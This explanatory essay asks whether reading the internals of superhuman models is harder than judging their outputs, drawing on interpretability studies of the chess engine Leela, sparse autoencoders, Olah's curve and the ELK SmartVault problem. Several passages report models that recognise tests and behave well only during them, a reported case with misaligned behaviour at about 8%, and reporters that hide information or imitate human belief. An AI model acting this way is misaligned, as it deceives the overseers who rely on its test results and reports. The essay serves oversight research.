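# Is it harder to extract useful features from superhuman models than to evaluate their outputs?

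## The two tasks and what "harder" means

Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether to accept what it produces. The overseer is the person who decides, alone or with help from other AI systems. While the overseer is better at the task than the system, oversight is like marking an exam. It becomes a research problem when the model is superhuman, meaning that it outperforms the best humans on the task in question, though not necessarily on every task. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Methods that help overseers judge work they could not judge unaided are called scalable oversight.

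Output evaluation means judging a model by what it produces, such as answers, plans, code or moves. Feature extraction means finding a variable inside the model and establishing what it represents, so that an overseer can use it. Neural networks are easier to inspect this way than brains, because anyone who runs a network can record every number it computes. Some researchers expect that when a model is more capable than its overseer, its internals will be harder to read than its outputs are to judge. Others expect the reverse, and some hold that the two tasks are one problem.

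### A move no grandmaster can assess

Suppose a chess engine recommends that White give up a rook for no apparent gain. The strongest grandmasters study the position and cannot tell whether the move wins or loses. White's coach, who has to decide whether to trust the engine, is the overseer.

Chess suits the purpose because, as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) notes, it was one of the first domains in which AI became superhuman. It also has an engine open to inspection, Leela Chess Zero, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) call the strongest neural chess engine in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Leela's neural network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then explores the continuations that the network rates highly. Without the search, the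 network is weaker, at roughly grandmaster level, and most interpretability work on Leela studies this bare network. The results therefore concern a model about as strong as its best human overseers, and applying them to superhuman play takes some extrapolation.

The coach can evaluate the output by analysing the move, working through Black's replies as far as human calculation reaches, or by having strong players or engines play from the position many times and counting the results. The rules of chess determine the result of every game, so playing the position out brings the coach close to ground truth (the correct answer, established independently of both model and overseer) without needing to understand the move. This evidence is limited because human players may squander a winning position, and if the same engine plays both sides, any blind spot it has affects both.

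The alternative is to read the activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. In the version of Leela that researchers have studied most, each of 15 layers produces 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Some of these numbers may contain a trace of the follow-up that justifies the sacrifice, or a sign that no such follow-up exists.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction or other pattern in a model's activations that tracks some property of the input or of the model's reasoning. A direction here means a weighted sum of the activations that rises and falls with the property. Researchers have found such a direction for material advantage in chess, for example. This is a working definition, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 29-author review, that there is still no satisfying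 formal one.

The simplest tool for reading a feature is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned offset, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is then an estimate of the probability that the property holds. When an input spans many positions, as a long text does, the linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the weighted sums over all of them.

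To train a probe, someone has to supply labeled examples, some in which the property holds and some in which it does not. Training then adjusts w and b until the probe separates them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this for Leela with a slightly richer probe that compares the activations of two squares. They trained it to predict where the player's following move would land, after the move under consideration and the opponent's reply. It succeeded 92% of the time, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from Leela's training rather than the probe's. The labels came from chess puzzles with known solutions. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because there is no reason to expect a network that fails a puzzle to represent the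 best line. The coach can also run the probe on the mysterious rook sacrifice, but nobody has a solution to check its answer against.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard version, which with simplified symbols has an encoder and a reconstruction:

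f = ReLU(E(h − c) + a)

ĥ = Df + c

The matrix E, with the offsets a and c, turns the activations h into a long list f of feature strengths, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The matrix D turns the list back into an approximation ĥ of the original activations. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises, on average over many inputs,

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

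The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature strengths to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The features an SAE finds have no names, so they still have to be interpreted. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model that had learned chess from lists of moves. The features included one for a knight on f3, one for a rook attacking a queen anywhere on the board, and one for moves that answer a check by creating a pin. The team could verify these because chess defines concepts such as a pin exactly. Concepts in ordinary text are rarely defined so exactly, so Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a human test instead. They looked at five text excerpts, four of which activated a given feature, and tried to pick out the one that didn't. They averaged 65% over 56 features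 from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored more than 80% on a third of the features and less than 30% on one in seven. Most features in that sample meant something to a person, but a minority had no meaning that the testers could find. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a person understands a feature, since they can spot the odd excerpt without being able to say what the feature does in the model.

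### Three aims of extraction

How much an overseer must extract depends on the goal. Sharkey and colleagues observe that some goals require understanding a single component, while others require understanding the entire model. It helps to separate three goals.

The most modest feature to extract is one yes/no fact. The coach may only want to know whether the network's activations represent the position after the sacrifice as won. For a language model, the fact might be whether a statement is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the activations of small models such as Llama-3-8B on true and false statements, then trained a linear probe to separate the two. The probe worked best on the middle layers. The paper concludes that a wrong answer does not always mean the model was unable to determine the right one.

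A more demanding aim is to list the factors behind one decision. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to do this with a newer Leela network and a position in which White's queen can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. Using close relatives of SAEs, the team switched individual features off or moved them to other squares to see how the probabilities changed. They identified features that represent White's bishop supporting h7, and a feature for the squares that Black's rook defends, which do not include h7. They traced the checkmate's low probability to White's own pawn on g2. When they switched off the feature for that pawn, the probability rose to 90.6%.

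The most ambitious aim is to explain the model fully enough to predict what it will do on any input. Nobody has done this for Leela or for any large language model. Lin and colleagues report features that they could not interpret, and they cannot tell whether the cause is the network, their tools or the limits of human chess understanding. Sharkey and colleagues note that the SAE approach requires a separate SAE for every layer, typically with more parameters than the layer itself, and that SAEs lose information. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

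### When a feature is useful

A feature is useful to an overseer when reading it corrects a mistake the overseer would have made by judging the outputs alone. A feature can be real and correctly interpreted without meeting this standard.

Leela is a good test of this standard. Sandmann and colleagues applied the part of the network that selects moves to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what the network would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a worse move. The winning move was usually a sacrifice or another forcing move, and the final layers favoured a safer one. A coach who saw only the network's chosen move would have accepted a mistake, even though the right move could be read from an earlier layer.

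But the chosen move is only one of Leela's outputs. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of these puzzles that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one the network chose. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela's training uses, the correct move came first in 99.4% of cases. Reading the internals is therefore useful in thousands of puzzles if the overseer sees only the network's chosen move, but in a small remainder at most if the overseer also uses the win estimates or the search. Any claim that internals reveal something extra depends on how thoroughly the overseer examined the outputs.

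Acting on such a reading is also difficult. Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play one another, and the next-to-last layer reached a rating of 1670, against 2268 for the full network. A coach who sided with the earlier layer at every disagreement would play much worse chess. The researchers knew when to side with it because the puzzles came with solutions.

### Three measures of difficulty

Cost per judgement is what the overseer spends to reach one verdict, including a share of any preparation. This cost is very low for a probe that checks a single fact. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that a model already in use produces its activations anyway, so a probe can reuse them at no extra cost. The probe must first be trained, but *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single 20-gigabyte graphics processor was enough for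 this, after which each case adds one linear layer of computation. The linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters; the paper estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that two of the language models it tests as alternative monitors have around 8 billion each. Grandmaster analysis, or several hundred games from one position, costs far more. These figures exclude payment for the people who write the labels, which may be the largest expense when only experts can recognise the property.

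Reliability on cases no one can check is the share of verdicts that are right when the overseer has no ground truth, so nobody can measure it directly. Anthropic proposes estimating it with tasks on which human specialists succeed and unaided non-specialists fail. The non-specialists do the overseeing, and their verdicts are scored against the specialists' answers. In chess, for example, a club player would judge positions that grandmasters have already settled. The method can be used to score either task, but it can't establish with certainty how reliable overseers are on problems where the specialists also fail.

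On this measure the ranking for a single fact reverses, at least in chess. Playing out the sacrifice works whether or not anyone understands it. The probe works only if a pattern from solved puzzles also holds in a position unlike them, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, which may be spurious. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the probe experiment on Leela, accuracy reached 90% on puzzles that the network solves but only 79% on those where it found the right move and then abandoned it, which are the cases where the coach needs the probe. Part of the gap may reflect harder positions, since probes on a random network also did worse there. Outside chess, playing out a decision is often impossible. Nobody can run a medical treatment or a company's ten-year plan several hundred times to count the results, so overseers have to evaluate the output by analysis, which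 fails when the model is stronger than they are.

Worst-case behaviour is how a method performs on the most misleading input or model it could face, however rare. Average performance is a poor guide to this, because a model that optimises against its overseer will produce the rare case deliberately. When a human analyses a game, the worst case is a move that looks sound as far ahead as the analyst can calculate but loses just after. For methods that examine a model's internals, Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that an adversary can build a model whose features look like something they are not. A probe that has 99% average accuracy but is easy to evade would rank well on the resources it needs and badly on worst-case behaviour.

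Which task is harder depends as much on the overseer's aim as on the measure of difficulty. Outputs can reveal much about the factors behind one decision, even though activations would seem to have a clear advantage there. When Lin and colleagues removed the g2 pawn from the board and ran the network again, the checkmate rose to 91.7%, almost the same as when they switched off the pawn's internal feature. An overseer with no access to the activations could have found this factor by removing the pieces one at a time. The activations also showed how the pawn mattered. With its feature off, another feature that tracks whether White's queen has protection fell by 37%. Whether a coach needs this extra detail depends on what the coach plans to do next. Someone who wants to learn from the engine needs it, and researchers have already tried to teach people concepts drawn from AlphaZero, an earlier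 engine.

Fully describing a model's internals would take far more effort than testing its outputs, since testing can begin today and a complete description of even one large network is out of reach. Yet no amount of testing covers every position, and a complete description would apply even to positions that nobody has thought to try. An overseer who mainly fears the worst case may therefore rank the two tasks in the opposite order from one who must approve many moves quickly.

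## The case that reading the internals is harder

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah is among the researchers most optimistic about reading neural networks, yet he has predicted that the work will get harder once models pass human level. Evan Hubinger described the prediction in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and called the account "pretty accurate". In the predicted curve, the readability of a model's internals starts high, dips as models become more capable, recovers until they perform about as well as people, and then falls.

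The simplest models, such as linear regression, are readable because each coefficient gives the weight of one input. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read. Olah theorizes that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Models with more capacity have crisper concepts, and Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet. He expects models past human level to have concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien, presumably because a model that outperforms people draws distinctions that people do not.

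When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would fall on the curve, Olah replied that he could only speculate, but he thought it must have abstractions that human players lack and hoped that people could learn them with effort. He wrote that abstractions on the falling part of the curve would be extremely useful to anyone who internalised them but would "take more and more effort to understand". He was predicting increasing difficulty, not a hard limit. He added that even ordinary image classifiers have abstractions that are unfamiliar until someone studies them at length, and that he had learned a great deal from them about telling dog breeds apart.

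The evidence for the curve is thin, because the climb is based largely on comparisons between image classifiers and the final fall was a hypothesis. A model might also outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster or to more cases, without having any alien ones. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with evaluation rules that people had largely written. Attempts to teach people concepts from superhuman game-playing programs are a more direct test, though Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed Hubinger's post, knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from a program's internals.

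Hubinger doubts that the final fall in readability is inevitable. He suspects that it reflects the limits of a human overseer, and that readability might keep rising or level off for an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants. Olah later came closer to this position. According to the essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that current approaches may prove insufficient and that interpretability may have to rely on AI automation. AI assistants would make internals easier to read, but they can also help people judge outputs, so their help does not by itself change which task is harder.

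### Testing outputs against the world

Olah's curve compares weak models with strong ones, but an overseer needs to compare reading a strong model's internals with judging its outputs, which also become harder to judge as models improve. The case that internals are harder therefore needs a reason why output evaluation would stay more reliable. The most basic reason is that outputs have to work outside the model. A chess move has to win games, code has to run, and an answer has to make sense to the person who asked. An overseer can often observe whether an output works without understanding how it works.

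Activations only have to work for the later layers of the same network. Training adjusts the layers together, so any encoding will do as long as the later layers can decode it. Suppose one layer passes the activations h straight to the next, which multiplies them by its weights W. Now replace h with Rh, where R is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WR⁻¹. The next layer computes

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

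so the output is exactly the same, although every individual activation may have changed. Other operations in real networks limit this freedom, but nothing in ordinary training favours the encoding that a person would find easiest to read. A probe can cope with any of these encodings, because its own training finds the right weights for whichever one the network uses. It needs labeled examples to do so, and for a concept that no human has, nobody can supply the labels.

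An overseer who reads a model's internals correctly may still not know whether to accept its work. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of a feature that appears to respond to guns, which could mean that the model is dangerous or only that it can recognise a dangerous object. The essay also points out that part of a system's reasoning can lie outside it. If an AI system looks up a recipe in a book and follows it, its internals may contain the habit of consulting the book but not the recipe, so the overseer learns more from watching what it cooks.

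This advantage of outputs depends on how easily people can test them. The same essay repeats an argument that a very capable AI's outputs act on a world that nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell by inspecting them whether the consequences will be good. The advantage is therefore large in chess and small for a ten-year business plan.

### Clear concepts can be hard to find

Filan argued in his review that, even where Olah's curve is high, a network may use concepts that people would easily understand but can't recover from its weights. He compared this with neuroscience, where researchers struggle to recover human concepts in detail from the wiring and chemistry of the brain, even though those concepts are by definition easy for humans to understand. The comparison overstates the difficulty somewhat, since researchers can record and alter every activation in a network. Olah's team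 had made real progress by inspecting weights and neurons by hand, but Filan did not expect such laborious work to scale.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recount in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers at DeepMind spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that handled one specific task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but those components did worse when the researchers changed the format of the task slightly. This suggests that other parts of the model also contributed.

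Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in 2025 that reading internals would probably not provide highly reliable safeguards, though he once believed it was the only realistic path to them. Networks spread features across many neurons in ways that are not obvious, an effect called superposition, and SAEs miss some features and make others easy to misinterpret. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. Nanda suspects that networks contain some clean structure along with a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but admits that he can't be sure.

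The long tail matters most to an overseer who wants to show that something is absent. Finding a feature for deception would be evidence of a problem, but failing to find one means little if the tools are known to miss features. Nanda asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before drawing a conclusion. One reply was that an overseer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. This works only if people's descriptions capture everything the features in that part do, but a feature's exact activation strength may carry information that its description omits.

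Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could shrink the unexplained part of a model to 0.1%. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. They argue that if such a short explanation were complete, the model would not have needed to be so large. Compressing the explanation leaves out unusual cases, where the risks often arise.

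Olah compares interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable code, and accepts that the result could be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, proposed testing such a translation by whether it can replace the original network without losing accuracy. The SAE reconstruction of GPT-4 showed that current methods are far from passing this test.

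These arguments are stronger against trying to explain a whole model than against trying to read a single fact from it. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, a set of methods that read and alter patterns across many neurons without first explaining how the network produces them.

### Features have no answer key

An overseer who interprets a feature needs some way to check the interpretation. Chess games end in a win, a loss or a draw, but there is no comparable record of what a network represents. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs, such as whether the inputs that activate a feature most strongly look alike, or whether switching the feature off has the expected effect.

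These signs can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, after randomizing its weights so that it had learned nothing. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive. A random network presumably still passes on information about which words a review contains, and the probe can learn to use it. The paper also cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in random networks.

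A comparison with a randomised copy of the network catches some of these errors. The look-ahead result that Jenner and colleagues reported for Leola passed this control, but Méloux and colleagues consider it a very easy test to pass. They see a deeper problem in that a network's recorded activity often fits several incompatible explanations. If two mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour, a researcher may switch one off, see no change because the other takes over, and wrongly conclude that the first was irrelevant. The same ambiguity affects attempts to explain a model from its inputs and outputs alone, but an overseer can often accept or reject an output without explaining it.

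Researchers can test an interpretability tool against a known answer by planting a feature themselves. Olah's team at OpenAI played an "auditing game" in which one person secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another person then had to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Success is good evidence that a tool works on alterations of that kind, but weaker evidence that it works on features that emerge in ordinary training, particularly those nobody would think to plant because people have no concept of them.

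### The complexity of finding circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one task. For instance, many image classifiers detect dogs by combining neurons for left-facing dogs with neurons for right-facing dogs. Finding the circuit behind a decision is one way to list the factors that produced it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how much computation this takes for multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form part of today's large language models.

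Their basic problem takes a network M, an input x and a size limit u, and asks for a set of neurons C such that

|C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x)

where |C| is the number of neurons in the set and C(x) is the output when only those neurons are active. Checking one candidate is quick, since it only requires running the reduced network. The difficulty is the number of candidates. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

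They classified many variants of the problem, including these:

| What the overseer wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to every example in one set and to none in another | Polynomial time |
| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output for one input, and one neuron it cannot work without | Polynomial time |
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output for one input | NP-complete |
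| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output for every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most experts believe is harder still |
| A limited part of the input that fixes the output, whatever the rest contains | NP-hard |

Finding small circuits is intractable even in shallow networks, and even if the circuit only has to be guaranteed to be almost as small as possible. But finding neurons that separate two sets of examples is easy, and this is similar to what a probe does. The hardness results matter more for overseers who want to know how a network reached its decision than for those who want to read one fact from it.

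Adolfi and colleagues use the results to explain why published circuits often disappoint. A well-known search method removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the network's behaviour barely changes. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits. It can find a circuit that works on the tested inputs and has at least one essential neuron, along with an unknown number of superfluous ones. Such a circuit may look faithful on a test set but behave differently from the network on other inputs.

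Worst-case hardness means that any fast algorithm will fail on some networks, but those may not include the networks people actually train. Other NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers can translate the search for a circuit on a single input into one of them, satisfiability, for which good solvers exist. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier, although the authors think the evidence so far points the other way. They caution that their results should not stop people from trying to interpret networks.

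The proofs also do not show that stronger models are harder to read, because the worst case depends on the number of neurons and is the same for a weak network and a superhuman one of the same size. Explaining a decision from the outside can be just as hard as reading the internals. Removing chess pieces one at a time, as with the g2 pawn, is quick. But finding a small set of pieces that would guarantee the network's choice wherever the others stood resembles the last problem in the table, which is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. Evaluating outputs is easier mainly when the overseer wants to judge the move and doesn't need an explanation of it.

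### Partial readings can still help

Nanda did not conclude that people should rely on outputs instead. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, also have serious flaws, because models can already recognise some tests and may behave well only during them. He objected to people rejecting black-box methods as unreliable while overlooking equally basic problems with interpretability. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable (something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) for AI systems far more capable than people. He has limited confidence in this view, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might transform the field before such systems exist.

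Reading a model's internals can be worth doing alongside output evaluation, even if it is less accurate on its own, as long as it catches some of the dangerous cases that output evaluation misses. Suppose people who review outputs miss 10% of dangerous cases and a probe misses 40%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. If the probe misses every case that the reviewers miss, together they still miss 10%.

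In line with this view, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as it announced in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The researchers were disappointed with progress on that goal, and the error in SAE reconstructions showed no sign of going away. They had also expected probes built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. They do not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time and investment. Nanda now favours simpler tools, and told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

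*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on an example which shows that a useful intervention on a model's internals can require little understanding of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers had only a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model, and they still had to look at its outputs to see the misbehaviour.

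## The case that the two are the same problem

Nanda treats reading a model's internals and judging its outputs as separate methods whose flaws may partly cancel out. A third view holds that both methods face the same difficulty. An overseer who can't tell a true answer from a convincing one may also be unable to tell a feature that tracks the truth from one that tracks what people find convincing. If so, judging the features is as hard as judging the answers.

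### The SmartVault

The argument grew out of work on getting AI systems to report what they have learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced this problem through an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates its many sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow how the system uses the machinery.

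The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted result. The owner only needs to see whether the diamond is still there at the end of the video, and does not have to understand the actions.

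This is output evaluation, and it fails if the search finds a plan that only makes the diamond look safe, such as replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera. Extra cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues look for the answer inside the predictor instead. To forecast correctly that a hacked camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor must somehow take the hacking into account, so its activations should contain the fact the owner needs. They call this latent knowledge. They have no formal definition of knowledge and restrict themselves to clear-cut cases, such as a diamond that is plainly no longer in the room.

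To extract this knowledge, they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People can train it only on questions they can answer themselves. They might use examples from a vault run by a weaker AI, whose attempts at tampering are obvious to anyone watching. They then hope the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger system tampers in ways nobody can see. A probe is in effect a reporter for a single yes/no question, so probes can fail in the same ways.

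### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues show how this hope could fail by imagining that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Observing some of the variables lets a reasoner infer probabilities for the others. The researchers do not expect real neural networks to be this tidy. They chose Bayes nets because a method that works no matter how a predictor reasons must also work in this simple case.

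The predictor's net and the human net contain different variables. The predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the first kind of description into the second. It finds the points that contain diamond, works out which human category they fall into, and gives that category as its answer. Its answers therefore match what the predictor represents as true.

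The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the predicted video, and does not use the points in space. If a thief leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

During training, people can see everything that matters, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. The inductive bias of training, meaning the kind of solution it tends to find when several fit the data, then determines which reporter it produces. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, because a good simulation of human judgement reproduces those mistakes.

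An invented example shows how much a few mistakes can matter. Suppose a language model correctly represents whether each of 1,200 statements is true. People can check 1,000 of them but not the other 200, and would get 60 of those 200 wrong if they had to judge them. The table shows how many of each reporter's answers match the labels for the checkable statements and the truth for the uncheckable ones.

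| Statements | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 checkable, all labels correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 checkable, 20 labels wrong | 980 | 1,000 |
| 200 uncheckable | 200 | 140 |

With correct labels, both reporters score 100%. With 20 wrong labels, training selects the simulator, because it matches every label and the translator does not. In practice, nobody can fill in the last row, because that requires the correct answers. The overseers would end up with a reporter that matched every label but was wrong on 30% of the statements they needed it for.

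Christiano and colleagues consider wrong labels the more manageable part of the problem. Trainers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, use an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and recheck any label that has an unusually large effect on the result. But even if they found and discarded the 20 wrong labels in the invented example, both reporters would match the 980 that remained, so training could still produce the simulator.

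### Penalties meant to favour the translator

One way to break the tie is regularization, which adds a penalty for some property that the simulator should have to a greater degree than the translator. Training then minimises

loss = error rate + λR

where R measures the property and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the invented example with 20 wrong labels, the translator has an error rate of 0.02 and the simulator has none. The translator therefore wins only if

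λ(R_simulator − R_translator) > 0.02

With correct labels, any positive difference is enough. Either way, the method needs a property that is reliably lower in the translator.

Penalizing complexity favors the translator only if it is simpler than the simulator, which depends on the predictor. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between two sets of concepts, but that dictionary can be large. Christiano and colleagues worked through a case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their imaginary predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects that stand still, flicker or move. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its complexity grows in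 proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator stores only the people's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the translator is more complex, so the difference in the formula is negative and a larger λ favors the simulator more.

Another penalty, on the total computation behind an answer, should favour the translator because the predictor computes its predicted video last. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait for the video, because a clue to the theft might still appear in it. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and will steal the diamond only if this works. When the tampering happens, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe,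 but not yet certain whether it will be. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain will finish sooner than the translator. If this shortcut ever saves computation during training, the penalty can favour it.

These counterexamples show that training could produce a simulator, but not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues treat research as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another tries to describe a conceivable case where it fails, however unlikely. The game suits their goal of finding a method that works in the worst case, but it doesn't measure how often the worst case occurs. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

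In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the report, offered money for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes. A winning proposal had to survive all the counterexamples published by then, and the judges then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Two situations can produce the same video when the diamond is safe in only one of them, and the translator would give different answers where the simulator would repeat itself. But a simulator can also earn this reward by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video. Others proposed rewarding only useful variation, such as answers that help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's activations. A bad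 reporter could then hide information about the activations in its wording or, if the trainers prevent that, in its answers to questions that nobody can check.

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. Suppose a thief steals the diamond again and again, each time putting a screen in front of the camera faster, until the movement fits between two frames of the video. The diamond is gone every time, so the translator always answers that it is gone. The simulator gives the same answer until the screen moves too fast to see, then switches abruptly to "safe". Marks suggested penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. The Alignment Research Center objected that a small change in activations might represent a large change in the world. If a predictor stored its picture of the world as sentences, for instance, adding the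 word "not" would be a small change that reversed the meaning, so the translator's answers would have to change abruptly too.

### From reporters to features

Christiano and colleagues think overseers could not avoid the problem by reading the predictor's features directly, even though this leaves no reporter that could learn to imitate people. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the diamond is in the room. The neuron might track whether a human would think the diamond is there. They allow that the neuron's connections to other neurons might show which of the two it tracks.

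Interpretability is hardest when a familiar concept corresponds to a complicated function of many activations. A researcher who searches through enough complicated functions will find some that behave as expected, even if the network doesn't use them. The researcher then has to choose between interpretations by checking whether they are consistent with one another and judging which are least likely to be inventions. These checks serve the same purpose as the penalties on reporters. Anyone who could specify them fully could use them either to train a reporter or to automate interpretability, so the paper calls the two approaches "extremely closely related".

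The same problem can arise with tools in use today. In the invented example, a probe trained on the 1,000 labels could learn to track either the truth or what people believe, just as the reporter could. If the model has a feature for each, the belief feature matches 20 more of the labels than the truth feature does. With an SAE, whoever interprets the features has to decide which one represents truth. If that person shares the mistakes behind the 20 wrong labels, the truth feature will seem to be the one that misfires.

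Marks, by then an interpretability researcher, returned to the problem in 2024 with a simplified version. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs A if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in A

The classifiers are meant for a larger set of inputs, D, and the overseer has to identify which one is more accurate on D. The overseer can study both classifiers' activations on inputs from A, but has no labeled examples on which the classifiers disagree. In the harder version, the overseer doesn't see unlabeled examples of disagreement either. The overseer's skill at judging outputs doesn't matter here, because both classifiers give the same outputs on A. Any useful evidence has to come from how they reach their answers.

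In one of Marks's examples, the first classifier gives a superhuman model's best estimate of whether a statement is true, and the second estimates whether smart people think it is true. Marks imagined the overseer using SAEs to list the features that affect each classifier's output and then trying to interpret them. Even assuming that the SAEs captured everything important, which he thought unrealistic, he expected the interpretation to fail completely. The overseer would have a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" and might have no way to tell which was which.

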